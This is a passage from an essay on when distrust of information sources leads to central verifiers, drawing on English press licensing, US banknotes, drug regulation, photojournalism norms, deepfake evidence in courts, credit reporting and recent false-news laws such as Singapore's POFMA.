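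Some clauses would have helped the readers in Johns's account be a little surer where a book had come from. Anyone who put another printer's name or mark on a book without permission lost the copies, and pirates had to pay a penalty for each one. Johns also says that printers long supported government regulation because it gave them a stable market. In 1660 a group of printers who resented the booksellers' power petitioned the king for a company of their own, offering him censorship in exchange for a commercial advantage. They described the company as "the only means" of stopping seditious books.

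The king's officials did not trust the book trade to censor itself. Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, thought the printers and booksellers of the Stationers' Company were themselves undermining control. He personally licensed many kinds of books, and the work of suppressing unlicensed ones moved from the company to the Crown's agents. By then the company had its monopoly mainly as a reward, since others were doing most of the policing.

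### What replaced licensing

Parliament let the Act lapse in 1679, revived it in 1685 and let it lapse permanently in 1695. During the first lapse, the king again acted, issuing a proclamation in 1680 to suppress all unlicensed news books.

Deazley traces the final decision largely to the philosopher John Locke and his friend Edward Clarke, a member of parliament. Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he was angrier about bad books. The stationers had a monopoly on the Latin classics, and Locke complained that their editions were "scandalously ill printed" and sold at "excessive rates". The Commons gave the House of Lords similar reasons, saying that the Act had failed in its purpose, restrained trade and let the company abuse its position, and that the ordinary courts could already punish treasonable writing.

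Locke had a personal grievance as a book buyer and may have exaggerated. Even so, his complaint counts against the view that licensing was an answer to unreliable books. A publisher with the sole right to print Cicero could sell a bad edition as easily as a good one, and scholars were still complaining about errors after the company had controlled the trade for well over a century.

After 1695 the government could still prosecute writers and printers, but only after publication. The stationers lobbied for new protection and got the Statute of Anne in 1710. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever had bought the rights, 14 years of exclusive printing, with another 14 if the author was still alive. Johns sees the statute as the real replacement for licensing because it separated authorized books from pirated ones. Readers went back to judging publishers by reputation, with some help from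 the law against copying.

Johns is persuasive about the problem readers had and why an honest bookseller's name was valuable. But fear of sedition and the pursuit of profit explain the central verifier much better than distrust does. Readers did not ask for the charter or the Act. The Crown had nearly the opposite worry from theirs, that people would believe what they read and rebel. In the terms Ferrara uses for synthetic media, the government was acting against credulity, and readers who doubted their books had to manage by themselves.

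### Ten thousand kinds of banknote

Americans in the early 19th century had a similar problem with money. There was no national paper currency, so private banks issued their own notes under state law. Mihm (2007), in *A Nation of Counterfeiters*, writes that there were more than ten thousand different kinds by 1860. The American Numismatic Society's *The Beginnings of the Secret Service* puts the number of issuing banks at over 1,600.

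A genuine banknote was a promise to pay the holder in gold or silver at the bank's counter. People who were offered a note from a distant town had to wonder whether the bank had issued it and whether the bank could pay. Counterfeiters copied real notes, invented new designs for real banks, turned ones into tens, replaced the names of failed banks with those of sound ones, and printed notes for banks that did not exist. Meanwhile, some properly chartered banks issued far more notes than they could redeem. Early American Crime quotes Mihm's description of an economy full of notes "neither totally real nor completely counterfeit". A good imitation of a sound bank's note could be more useful to a shopkeeper than a genuine note from a bank that had just failed, as long as the next person accepted it.

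Nobody knows how much of the money was fake. Estimates range from about a tenth to a half, and the Secret Service has often repeated a figure of between a third and a half for the Civil War years. The high figures deserve some suspicion because no one could count the counterfeits that passed as real. Lists of known fakes had thousands of entries, but each entry was a design, which might have circulated in a few copies or a great many.

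### How a merchant checked a note

Merchants relied on printed guides called counterfeit detectors, which came out monthly or even weekly. A shopkeeper in Ohio who was offered a $5 note from a Rhode Island bank would look up the bank by state and town. If the bank was missing or marked as failed, the note was probably worthless. If the bank was sound, the shopkeeper compared the note with short descriptions of the bank's known fakes, which might have the wrong picture in a corner, a misspelled word or a badly engraved signature.

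The shopkeeper then priced the note. Returning a note to the bank that issued it for redemption took time and money, so notes from distant banks were worth less than their face value. If the guide listed a discount of 2%, the shopkeeper would take the $5 note for $4.90. The customer could argue, offer a different note or go to another shop.

Detectors saved merchants much separate checking, as Diamond's theory of shared monitoring would predict, and several competed. They also had serious weaknesses. A new fake could circulate for weeks before it appeared in print. Counterfeiters could buy the guides too, learn which flaws had exposed their notes and fix them. The publishers were often brokers who traded banknotes, so they could profit from marking a bank down. Banks accused them of demanding money for a good rating. A merchant who distrusted one guide could buy another, but had no good way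 to tell which was honest.

People lived with this for decades, although they had once had a better system. The Second Bank of the United States, which had a federal charter, issued notes that people accepted across the country and restrained other banks by presenting their notes for payment. President Andrew Jackson thought the bank held too much power and vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. *A Nation of Counterfeiters*, Blevins's summary of Mihm's book, reports that Mihm considered this disastrous. State banks issued hundreds of new kinds of notes, and counterfeiting became easier. Although many Americans distrusted their money, enough of them had even less trust in a central bank.

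### What the war changed

The Civil War began in 1861, and the federal government soon ran short of gold to pay for it. In 1862 Congress authorized United States notes, known as greenbacks, which were backed only by the government's credit, and required people to accept them for most debts. Blockworks' *How fake money built America* quotes Mihm as saying that counterfeiting then went from "being a nuisance to being a threat to national sovereignty and sanctity". Forgers who had cheated shopkeepers and annoyed banks by copying, say, Rhode Island notes could now undermine the money the government used to pay its army.

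Congress created national banks with a law in 1863, which it replaced with a fuller one in 1864. A bank that joined had to buy federal bonds and deposit them with the Treasury, which gave it notes worth up to 90% of the bonds. These notes looked the same everywhere apart from the bank's name. Every national bank had to take the others' notes at full value, and the Treasury would pay the holders if a bank failed. The shopkeeper in Ohio no longer had to care whether a bank in Rhode Island was sound, and had only a few designs to learn.

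Many state banks preferred to keep issuing their own notes. In 1865 Congress voted to tax banks 10% on any state banknotes they paid out, starting the next year. A bank that lent $100 in its own notes might earn $6 or $7 a year in interest, so a $10 tax made the loan unprofitable. State banknotes had almost vanished within a few years. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1869, in an opinion by Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had promoted the national banking system as Treasury secretary.

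The last piece was the Secret Service, which the Treasury set up in 1865 to catch people who counterfeited federal money. A newspaper report from that September, quoted in WETA's *When the Secret Service Was Only Interested in Money* (2020), mentions one man arrested with five hundred fake $1 United States notes. The agency made more than 200 arrests in its first year. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Bridge for Sale*, Mihm said it protected the currency "phenomenally well".

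### Was it distrust or war finance?

The order of events suggests that war finance, more than distrust of banknotes, led to the national currency. Distrust had been common for half a century without producing one, and voters had supported Jackson against the nearest thing to it. Then the government needed money for the war, and the system was in place within five years. Secession had also removed most of the southern members of Congress, many of whom would have opposed such an increase in federal power. Requiring national banks to hold federal bonds was plainly a way to find buyers for the debt. According to Blevins, Mihm's story is ultimately about rising national power.

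But the need for money does not explain everything. The tax on state banknotes took effect after the fighting had stopped, and it was meant to stop banks from issuing them, not to raise revenue. The Secret Service also began work after the war, by which time the government and the banks in the national system had a currency to defend. Supporters of the system had promised safe, uniform money from the beginning, and the promise appealed to people because the old notes were so bad. Distrust probably made the change easier to sell and more popular afterward, but it seems unlikely that it would have been enough without the war.

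The results for ordinary users were very good. Certified Collectibles Group's *Counterfeit Capitalism* describes how the greenback gave people a confidence that had once depended on judging each note individually. Most people now handle money without looking at it. An earlier version of the essay, PMG's *Counterfeit Capitalism* (2011), quotes Mihm as saying that "our ignorance is a testament to just how secure we feel". This is a very clear example of what Nguyen calls unquestioning trust.

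The new system also let the government issue as many genuine notes as Congress allowed, a power no publisher of a detector ever had. In July 1864 a greenback dollar briefly bought less than 40 cents in gold, because the government had printed so many and might still lose the war. A merchant could therefore lose more on authentic money than on the old Rhode Island notes at a 2% discount. The government was now the only verifier that mattered, and as a borrower, it gained when its debts became cheaper to repay.

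### Food and medicines

Buyers of food and medicine in the late 19th century were in a worse position than the shopkeeper with a strange banknote, because they often had nothing to compare a product with. Dairies watered down milk and added formaldehyde to hide spoilage. Grocers sold coffee stretched with chicory or ground peas. "Patent medicines" were mostly secret recipes, sold under a brand name with promises to cure almost anything. Some syrups for teething babies contained morphine and many tonics were largely alcohol, so patients who felt better after taking a patent medicine had no way of knowing why.

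States passed their own food laws and hired chemists to test samples, but goods could cross state borders more easily than inspectors could. Doctors and pharmacists had published standards for common drugs in the *United States Pharmacopeia* since 1820, but these didn't cover secret remedies. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council to examine new products. A company that wanted the council's approval had to reveal what was in its drug and stop making false claims. The council published a list of the products it accepted, and the association opened a laboratory to test suspicious ones.

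The council was a competent private verifier with no legal power. A company could refuse to take part and advertise to the public in newspapers, which earned a great deal from patent medicine ads. The council's list was meant for doctors. Careless doctors could ignore it, and people who bought their own remedies at the drugstore never saw it.

Congress had passed a few narrow laws, on imported drugs for example, but it didn't pass a general federal law on food and drugs until 1906, after more than 25 years of failed bills. The public was disgusted by journalists' reports of secret remedies and dirty meatpacking plants. Some businesses also stood to gain from a law. H. J. Heinz wanted rules that would embarrass makers of cheaper food, and distillers of straight whiskey wanted action against rivals who sold flavored alcohol under the same name. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist,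 had campaigned for years for a law, which his own office would enforce. Distrust contributed much more to this law than to the Stationers' charter, but so did lobbying by people who would benefit.

### From labels to approval

The 1906 Act mainly required sellers to be honest. It banned adulterated goods and false labels in interstate trade. Labels on medicines had to name certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol, opium and cocaine, and say how much the product contained. Everything else could stay secret. A company could sell a useless or poisonous drug as long as the label was accurate about its contents. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not forbid false promises of a cure. Congress amended it the next year to forbid them, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, and a seller could claim to believe the promise.

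By the 1930s the agency that enforced the 1906 Act, now called the Food and Drug Administration, wanted much stronger powers. It put together an exhibit of harmful or worthless products that reporters called the "American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's own history, every product in it was legal. Although the reasons for distrust were well documented, the bill to replace the Act spent five years in Congress.

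In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and remarkably effective drug for infections. Children had trouble swallowing the tablets, so the company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet but poisonous liquid closely related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavor. The company checked the mixture's taste, look and smell but did not test its safety, which no law required. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

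Doctors in Oklahoma who had seen patients die contacted the American Medical Association, a private verifier, and its laboratory identified the poison. The association's council had never accepted the elixir, but doctors had prescribed it anyway. The FDA, the public verifier, then sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the elixir only because of its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so its label was false. If the company had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

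Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, notes that most of the arguments about the bill were over by 1937 and that the deaths hastened its passage. According to the FDA's history, the public outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions so that companies had to test a new drug before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes the agency's shift from policing, mostly by seizing bad drugs, to overseeing how companies evaluated new ones.

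The power to approve grew in steps, and the most important difference between them is what happened when officials did nothing.

| Law | What a drug maker had to do | What officials had to show to stop a drug | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act | Label the contents truthfully and name certain dangerous ingredients | The drug was adulterated or the label was false | The drug stayed on sale |
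| 1912 amendment | Also make no fraudulent claims to cure | A claim was false and the seller meant to deceive | The drug stayed on sale |
| 1938 Act | Submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug | The evidence was inadequate or the drug unsafe | Sales could begin after 60 days |
| 1962 amendments | Submit evidence that the drug was safe and worked | The evidence was inadequate | The drug stayed off the market |

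Under the first two laws, the government had to find a bad drug, usually after people had taken it, and prove its case. From 1938, the company had to prove its case before selling a new drug, but it could go ahead if the FDA didn't object. From 1962, it needed the FDA's explicit approval.

Labelling rules gave the FDA another kind of control that few people had expected. The 1938 Act required every drug to have adequate directions for use. The FDA decided that no directions could make some drugs safe for patients to take on their own judgement, and its regulations let companies omit the directions from drugs sold only on a doctor's prescription. A rule meant to inform buyers thus became a reason to stop them from buying certain drugs on their own. Congress wrote the distinction between prescription and over-the-counter drugs into law in 1951.

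Of the three cases, this one fits the demand claim best. Ordinary people were among those asking for a stronger verifier, including a mother in Oklahoma who wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt after the elixir killed her daughter. They had a strong reason to want an accurate one, since a mistake could kill them. But the victims had taken the medicine because they trusted their doctors and had heard about a wonder drug. After years of warnings had failed, a disaster caused by too much trust broke the deadlock in Congress.

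It is also the only one of the three in which the central verifier's job was to check whether claims were accurate, and there is good evidence that it sometimes did so under pressure. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. Under the 60-day rule she had to keep finding the application incomplete to stop it from taking effect, while the company complained to her superiors. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. A captured agency would probably have let the application take effect. Since 1992, however, companies have paid fees that cover a large part of the cost of reviewing their drugs, so the FDA now has some of the same dependence on the companies it judges that Shapiro found in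 accounting firms.

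## When did trust recover without a central verifier?

Around 1900, photographs became routine in American daily newspapers. Retouching and staging were common, so readers had good reason to doubt them. Yet no official or chartered company approved pictures the way English licensers had once approved books. Photographers and editors limited faking mainly by making it disgraceful. Courts and merchants also decided what to rely on without a central verifier, though the merchants' solution slowly became a concentrated private industry.

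### How faking became a disgrace

People doubted photographs long before AI. In 1869 the photographer William Mumler was charged with fraud for selling portraits in which dead relatives seemed to hover behind the sitter. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Joshua Habgood-Coote, 2023) quotes a newspaper column from that year: "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" When printers learned to reproduce photographs directly in the 1880s, they kept improving them by hand. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered all photographs "to a greater or lesser degree".

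In *I believe in faking*, the historian Andie Tucher (2017) describes how a debate about such pictures helped create the profession of photojournalism. It repeated an earlier debate among reporters, who in the 1880s had cheerfully used the word "fake" for colorful details they made up. An 1894 handbook advised young journalists that imagination was acceptable in "non-essentials". By the late 1890s serious newspapers had turned against the practice, and even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational New York World had put up newsroom signs reading "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!"

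Many photographers still defended faking. In 1902 one of them told the Photographers' Association of America, "I believe in faking," and the audience reportedly loved it. Newspaper photographers wanted a different reputation, so they presented themselves as reporters who had been at the scene and publicly condemned colleagues who cheated. Trade journals exposed one newspaper that printed a picture of the wrong city on fire and another that erased the onlookers around the king of England. A third had paid a young woman ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds to illustrate a suicide.

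This kind of pressure could work because a news photographer had a name, an employer and rivals who would enjoy exposing a fake. Readers also knew which newspaper had printed a picture and could buy a different one. But it did not end faking. In the 1920s the New York Evening Graphic was notorious for pasting real people's faces onto staged scenes. American Heritage's *Picture Snatchers* attributes the faking to intense competition and says a press photographer's only unpardonable sin was "to come back empty-handed".

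It is also unclear how much trust had been lost. No opinion polls exist from the period, and much of Tucher's evidence is what photographers wrote about themselves. In 1899 a former president of the Photographers' Association said that people regarded the camera's work as "the embodiment of the truth". The new norms may have done more to prevent a breakdown of trust than to repair one.

### Written codes

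Journalists soon began to write their norms down. Kansas editors adopted one of the first codes of ethics in 1910. In 1913 the New York World set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play to investigate complaints. Its director, Isaac White, noticed that the paper's reports of shipwrecks always mentioned the rescue of the ship's cat. A reporter explained that one wreck had involved a cat, and that after editors scolded the reporters who left it out, every reporter included a cat in later stories to be safe.

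The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a national code, the Canons of Journalism, in 1923. In it, the society called for truthfulness and accuracy but admitted to "lacking authority to enforce its canons". The society soon faced a test case in Frederick Bonfils of the Denver Post, whose paper had stopped attacking a corrupt oil lease after a profitable deal with the oil interests. Members argued for years about expelling Bonfils but never did.

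The law helped modestly. From 1912, newspapers that used cheap postal rates had to publish the names of their owners and label paid articles as advertisements. Nobody had to approve what the papers printed, but readers could find out who was responsible for it. Norms of accuracy depend on readers being able to do this, because it is hard to shame a publisher nobody can identify.

### Do norms still work when fakes are cheap?

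Habgood-Coote uses the history of faked photographs to answer a common fear about AI-generated video. The philosopher Regina Rini had argued that video lets people see an event almost as if they were present, without having to trust whoever filmed it. Recordings can therefore expose people who lie about what they said or did, and the risk of exposure keeps others honest. Once convincing fakes exist, viewers have to trust the person who filmed the video, as they would with any other testimony.

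Habgood-Coote replies that viewers never relied on the camera alone. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, without knowing who they are. Someone who believes a photograph similarly depends on a community of people who take, edit and publish pictures. Their photographs deserve trust if most of these people follow suitable norms. On this view, fake videos break a norm, much as misleading edits do. They make video less reliable but do not change the kind of knowledge it provides.

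Habgood-Coote accepts that trust in recordings would be unjustified if people flouted the norms on a catastrophic scale. But Habgood-Coote argues that fakes were so common in the past that anyone who thinks deepfakes have reached that scale would have to doubt recordings in general.

This last step is the weakest. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, calls the American illustrated press of the 1880s and 1890s perhaps the best historical model for a world full of deepfakes. But according to Tucher, daily newspapers then printed hardly any photographs, and "faking" usually meant modest retouching. Habgood-Coote does give worse examples, such as Eugène Appert, who after the Paris Commune of 1871 photographed actors posing as executioners and victims, pasted on the heads of real people, and sold the results as genuine.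 However, Appert needed a studio, actors and great skill. A person can reasonably trust a press that darkens the sky in its pictures and still distrust one that often shows events that never happened.

A source can also lose so much reliability that it hardly matters whether the kind of knowledge it provides has changed. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) explains that the philosopher Don Fallis measures how much viewers can learn from a video by comparing the probability that it would exist if the event had happened with the probability that it would exist if the event had not. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate took a bribe, and sees a video of it. If such a video would turn up for 50% of guilty candidates and 1% of innocent ones, the voter should now be about 85% sure. If cheap fakes raise the figure for innocent candidates to 25%, the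 voter should be only about 18% sure.

Norms can keep the figure for innocent candidates low only if people who break them have something to lose. A news photographer who broke them in 1905 could lose a job and a reputation, but someone who breaks them from an anonymous account can open another. In 2023 Habgood-Coote pointed out that making a convincing deepfake still took skill, many images of the target and considerable computing power. Judge Jesse Furman (2026) presented a draft rule for federal courts in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The rule's explanatory note says that any member of the public can make a convincing deepfake "with little effort and expense".

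Habgood-Coote suggests turning "deepfake" into a term of contempt, as "fake" became for news photographers, and taking away the profits from deepfake pornography. Online communities have sometimes enforced norms against strangers. In 2014, for example, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started a hashtag to expose accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. That worked because other users could recognize the impostors. Diamantis and colleagues object that norms are hard to enforce against fakes that nobody can tell from real recordings.

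The norms argument therefore works much better for known publishers than for anonymous ones. Viewers who distrust a clip with a broadcaster's logo can check the broadcaster's own channel. The broadcaster still has to judge footage from strangers, but it has staff to do so and a reputation to lose. If people respond to easily made fakes by relying on such publishers, they will depend on fewer sources, though still on several.

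### Photographs in court

Courts cannot depend on reputation in this way, because litigants have strong reasons to cheat and many will never appear in court again. When photographs arrived in the 19th century, some American judges thought they were nearly infallible. In 1882 the Supreme Court of Georgia allowed a jury to see a photograph of a murdered man's wound, and said it could not imagine a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". New York's highest court had been more cautious the year before. It compared a photograph to a painted portrait, which a jury could see if other testimony showed it was a good likeness.

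American courts still use versions of both ideas. Usually a witness who knows the scene testifies that the picture shows it accurately. Mnookin notes in *Photographic Evidence* that this witness need not be the photographer. If nobody saw the event, a court can treat the recording as a "silent witness". In one bank robbery, the camera started only after the robbers had locked the staff in the vault, so government witnesses explained how the camera worked and who had handled the film. In either case, the judge normally decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. The other side can then challenge it, and the jury decides how much to believe.

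Diamantis and colleagues argue that this system can also cope with deepfakes. They assume the worst case, in which fake recordings cost nothing to make and no expert can detect them. They call these "deepest fakes." They say courts have always faced a similar problem because anyone can lie. Medieval courts left the problem to God. An accused person might have to carry a hot iron for nine paces, and a priest or judge would inspect the burns three days later. Later courts refused to hear witnesses who seemed likely to lie, including the parties to a lawsuit. From the 1840s, legislatures began to drop these bans and let juries decide whom to believe.

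Jurors are not good at spotting liars. In experiments, people tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time. On this account, trials work because jurors also hear other evidence and lawyers can cross-examine witnesses about their motives and contradictions. Diamantis and colleagues imagine a woman who accidentally recorded a car crash while filming her dog's trick. She has no stake in the lawsuit, swears that she made the video, and brings her phone to court. AI could have generated the same video, but there is little reason to suspect her of using it.

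They also reject law professor Rebecca Delfino's proposal that the judge decide whether a recording is authentic and tell the jury not to question it. This would centralize verification on a small scale, since one official would judge authenticity instead of twelve jurors. Delfino (2025) proposes it because the usual methods, witness testimony and metadata (the technical details stored with a file), may not reveal AI manipulation.

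Honest but mistaken witnesses are the biggest problem for Diamantis and colleagues' case. Suppose a father saves a threatening voicemail that seems to come from his daughter's ex-husband. He can truthfully swear that he recognizes the voice and has not changed the recording. Cross-examination will reveal no motive to lie or contradiction, because he believes what he says. But a third person may have generated the message. The note to the draft federal rule also says that someone with knowledge of the subject may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. The woman with the dog avoids this problem only because she made the recording herself.

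Diamantis and colleagues see no problem if jurors come to distrust all recordings, since jurors are supposed to bring their experience of the world to court. Distrust may be the right response to weaker evidence, but verdicts will still be less accurate than they were when recordings were reliable. This will most hurt people who have no other evidence, such as a tenant who recorded a landlord's threat.

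The draft rule would keep the test simple unless a recording was suspicious. A party who claimed that a recording was a deepfake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic, and testimony from a witness who recognized the voice would not usually be enough.

In May 2026 the committee that Furman chairs decided that no such rule was needed for now. Only fifteen judges in a survey had reported dealing with deepfake issues. This is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in court, because a judge cannot report a fake that nobody noticed. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to reconsider the question.

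Diamantis and colleagues expect the public to learn the same habits as jurors, just as people learned not to believe everything they read online. But a court can compel witnesses to appear, spend days on a single recording, and settle doubtful cases by ruling against whoever has the burden of proof. Someone who sees a video on a phone has none of this. Courts also have some central power. Thousands of juries share the work of judging recordings, but the people in each case have to accept the result unless they can overturn it on appeal.

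### Credit reports

In the early 19th century, American wholesalers relied on letters of reference and personal acquaintance to decide which distant storekeepers they could trust to pay for goods bought on credit. According to the magazine Financial History (2017), this worked fairly well until economic downturns spread through the credit system, and as the country grew, wholesalers eventually had too many customers to know personally. The British bank Baring Brothers paid its own staff to travel and investigate borrowers, but most American firms could not afford to. Some New York wholesalers formed the Merchants Vigilance Association to share the cost of one investigator, but it did not last long.

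Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and antislavery campaigner, went out of business in the financial panic of 1837. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency in New York. Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency* calls it the first successful large-scale credit-reporting agency in the world. Lawyers and bankers around the country sent it reports on the character and finances of local businesspeople. A wholesaler with an order from an unknown storekeeper in Illinois could ask the agency about him instead of sending someone to investigate. By 1861 the agency had offices in eighteen American cities.

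This case supports the demand claim well. Bunk's *Rate the Room*, an excerpt from a history of credit, describes credit reporting as a new source of information that appeared after the crisis. Merchants paid for it voluntarily. Storekeepers had less choice, because a bad report could cut off their supplies even though they had never asked for a rating. Correspondents passed on opinions about storekeepers' marriages, parents and churches, and Tappan had to advertise that the agency was "not a system of espionage".

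As with other kinds of shared checking, costs favored the larger agency, which could afford to cover more towns and so attracted more subscribers. Even so, concentration was slow. John Bradstreet founded a rival agency in 1849, according to SNAC's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc*. According to a historical note from Emory University, the Mercantile Agency, by then called R. G. Dun & Company, merged with it only in 1933. Bureaus reporting on ordinary consumers consolidated earlier, during the reforming decades around 1900, according to a book review from the American Historical Association. Three companies now dominate that business in the United States.

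Historians disagree about how the credit agencies survived libel suits. In the usual account, judges came to see credit reports as useful and began to protect the agencies. In *The untold history of transparency*, Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage (2014) found that the court decisions and archives do not support this account. They say it came from lawyers who sympathized with the agencies or worked for them.

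Credit reporting shows that a verifier can become dominant without a law requiring people to use it. The agencies served the lenders who paid for their reports and relied on them, so this is not a clear case of capture. Careless reports harmed the consumers the agencies judged, who had no right under federal law to dispute their credit files until 1970.

### Comparing the cases

The table below scores these cases, along with English printing, American banknotes and medicines, on the four measures of centralization. On each measure, a case gets 0 if power was widely spread, 1 if the situation was mixed and 2 if power was highly concentrated. The scores are rough judgements.

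| Case | How many verifiers? | Compulsory? | Could users leave? | Who could withdraw approval? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English printing, 1662–1695 | A few licensers, each with a monopoly on certain subjects (2) | Yes (2) | Not lawfully (2) | Crown and church officials (2) | 8 |
| New US medicines since 1962 | One agency (2) | Yes (2) | Hardly (2) | The agency (2) | 8 |
| US paper money after 1865 | The federal government (2) | In practice (2) | Partly, by using coins or checks (1) | Congress and the Treasury (2) | 7 |
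| US business credit after 1933 | One leading agency (2) | No (0) | Lenders could, rated firms could not (1) | The agency (2) | 5 |
| US business credit, 1849–1933 | Two leading agencies (1) | No (0) | Lenders could, rated firms could not (1) | Either agency (1) | 3 |
| Photographs in US courts | A judge and usually a jury in each case (0) | Yes, for litigants (2) | Only by settling (1) | Judges and juries, case by case (0) | 3 |
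| US banknotes before 1862 | Several competing guides (1) | No (0) | Yes (0) | Each publisher, for its own guide (0) | 1 |
| US journalism codes from 1910 | Several associations (1) | No (0) | Yes (0) | Each association, for its own members (0) | 1 |
| US news photographs, about 1900–1930 | Many editors (0) | No (0) | Yes (0) | Each editor (0) | 0 |

People had reasons for distrust in the cases at both the top and bottom of the table, so distrust alone does not explain the difference between them. In three of the top cases, the government had a strong reason of its own to act or the harm was severe. The Crown feared sedition, the Union needed money for a war, and bad medicines killed people who could not have detected the danger.

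Organized businesses also stood to gain from central control in those three cases. The Stationers had a monopoly to protect, national banks benefited from the tax on their rivals' notes, and some food and whiskey producers wanted a law against cheaper competitors. For news photographs, the organized businesses were newspapers, which would have lost power to a licensor. The American Constitution also made it very hard for the government to license the press. The success of editorial norms therefore does not show that the public preferred them to a central verifier, which was hardly an option.

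Network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people use it, helped to concentrate money and credit reporting, but they were not enough by themselves. A banknote that everyone accepted would have been just as convenient in 1840 as in 1865, but Americans used thousands of kinds until the Civil War. Harm that people could not easily detect was not enough either. Newspaper readers could rarely discover that a photograph was fake, yet no central verifier of photographs emerged. With so few cases and so many possible causes, the table can rule out some simple explanations but cannot show how much each condition mattered.

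### The cases nobody remembers

These cases also cannot show how often distrust leads to a central verifier. Historians are more likely to study a breakdown that produced a lasting institution, because institutions keep archives. The Merchants Vigilance Association gets only a brief mention in the history of Tappan's agency, which succeeded where the association had failed. If Tappan's agency had failed too, few people would now discuss how merchants lost confidence in letters of reference.

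The distortion could be large. Suppose 20 of 100 breakdowns of trust led to a central verifier. If historians wrote about 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, then 69% of the 26 recorded cases would have led to a central verifier, compared with 20% of all cases.

Adding cases in which trust recovered without a central verifier does not remove the bias in the table, because looking for such cases creates the opposite bias. A researcher would do better to list breakdowns first, such as every major banking panic or wave of forgeries in several countries over a century, without knowing how each one ended, and then find out what people did next. Even that list would leave out episodes in which people quietly stopped relying on something and nobody recorded it.

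## Who uses the powers created by laws against false news?

Dozens of governments have passed laws against false information since 2016, providing many more cases to compare than the historical record does. In 2023, Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw counted 105 such laws in 78 countries between 2011 and 2022 for the Center for International Media Assistance, an American organization that supports independent media. Ninety-one of the laws date from 2016 or later, including 36 from 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic began. *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, 2025) raised the number of countries to 80, of which 75 had passed or amended a law since 2016.

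Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, searched all 193 member states of the United Nations and found that the number with at least one law against false news rose from 37 in 2016 to 102, more than half, in 2023. The definition is broad enough to include the United States, because of a 1996 law that mainly protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. All these counts also leave out how often governments enforce the laws. Some governments don't need a new law. Iran, for example, jails journalists for false reports under old defamation laws.

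### Who decides what is false

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *Most "Fake News" Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* (2024) examined 32 laws and bills from 31 countries. Only seven define false news. Fourteen clearly give a government body the power to decide what is false, such as the prosecutor general in Azerbaijan or a communications ministry in Myanmar's draft law. The other 18 are vague about who decides or name nobody, and the center concludes that the decision falls to the government by default. That conclusion may be hasty, because if a law creates a crime without naming a verifier, a court would normally decide at trial whether the statement was false. How much protection this gives depends on how independent the court is.

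Of the 27 laws and bills with clear penalties, 20 include prison, with maximum terms from less than a month in Lesotho to 20 years in Zimbabwe. Governments imprisoned 22 journalists on false-news charges between 2011 and 2015, and 225 between 2016 and 2022, according to Committee to Protect Journalists figures cited by Lim and Bradshaw.

Democracies and autocracies use different tools. Bradshaw and colleagues found 32 provisions that force someone to remove or correct content, and 28 of them were in autocracies, though the world has about as many democracies as autocracies. Liberal democracies had few provisions of any kind. Their prison terms mostly apply to people who knowingly help a foreign government interfere in politics. In Denmark, for example, the maximum term for this is 12 years.

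### How a correction order works in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which came into force in October 2019, is a useful case because the government publishes its orders. In March 2026, the law minister, Edwin Tong, ordered the editor of The Online Citizen, a news site critical of the government, to correct statements about the appointment of the Attorney-General. The order applied to an article and posts on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2026).

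Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (2019) lets any minister act if a false statement of fact has reached people in Singapore and the minister thinks responding is in the public interest. A statement counts as false if any part of it is false or misleading. The public interest includes security, public health, fair elections and preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government. An official body, the POFMA Office, must carry out the minister's instruction.

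The recipient must then publish a correction notice by a deadline and pay the cost, even if they had no reason to think the statement was false. The original can stay online beside the notice. An individual who refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An organization faces a fine of up to S$500,000.

If the recipient still refuses, the government can order the platform to act. In October 2024 the activist Kokila Annamalai did not correct posts about executions. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (2024) describes how Meta and X then had to alert users who had seen the posts. The table below lists the main orders, with totals from the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026).

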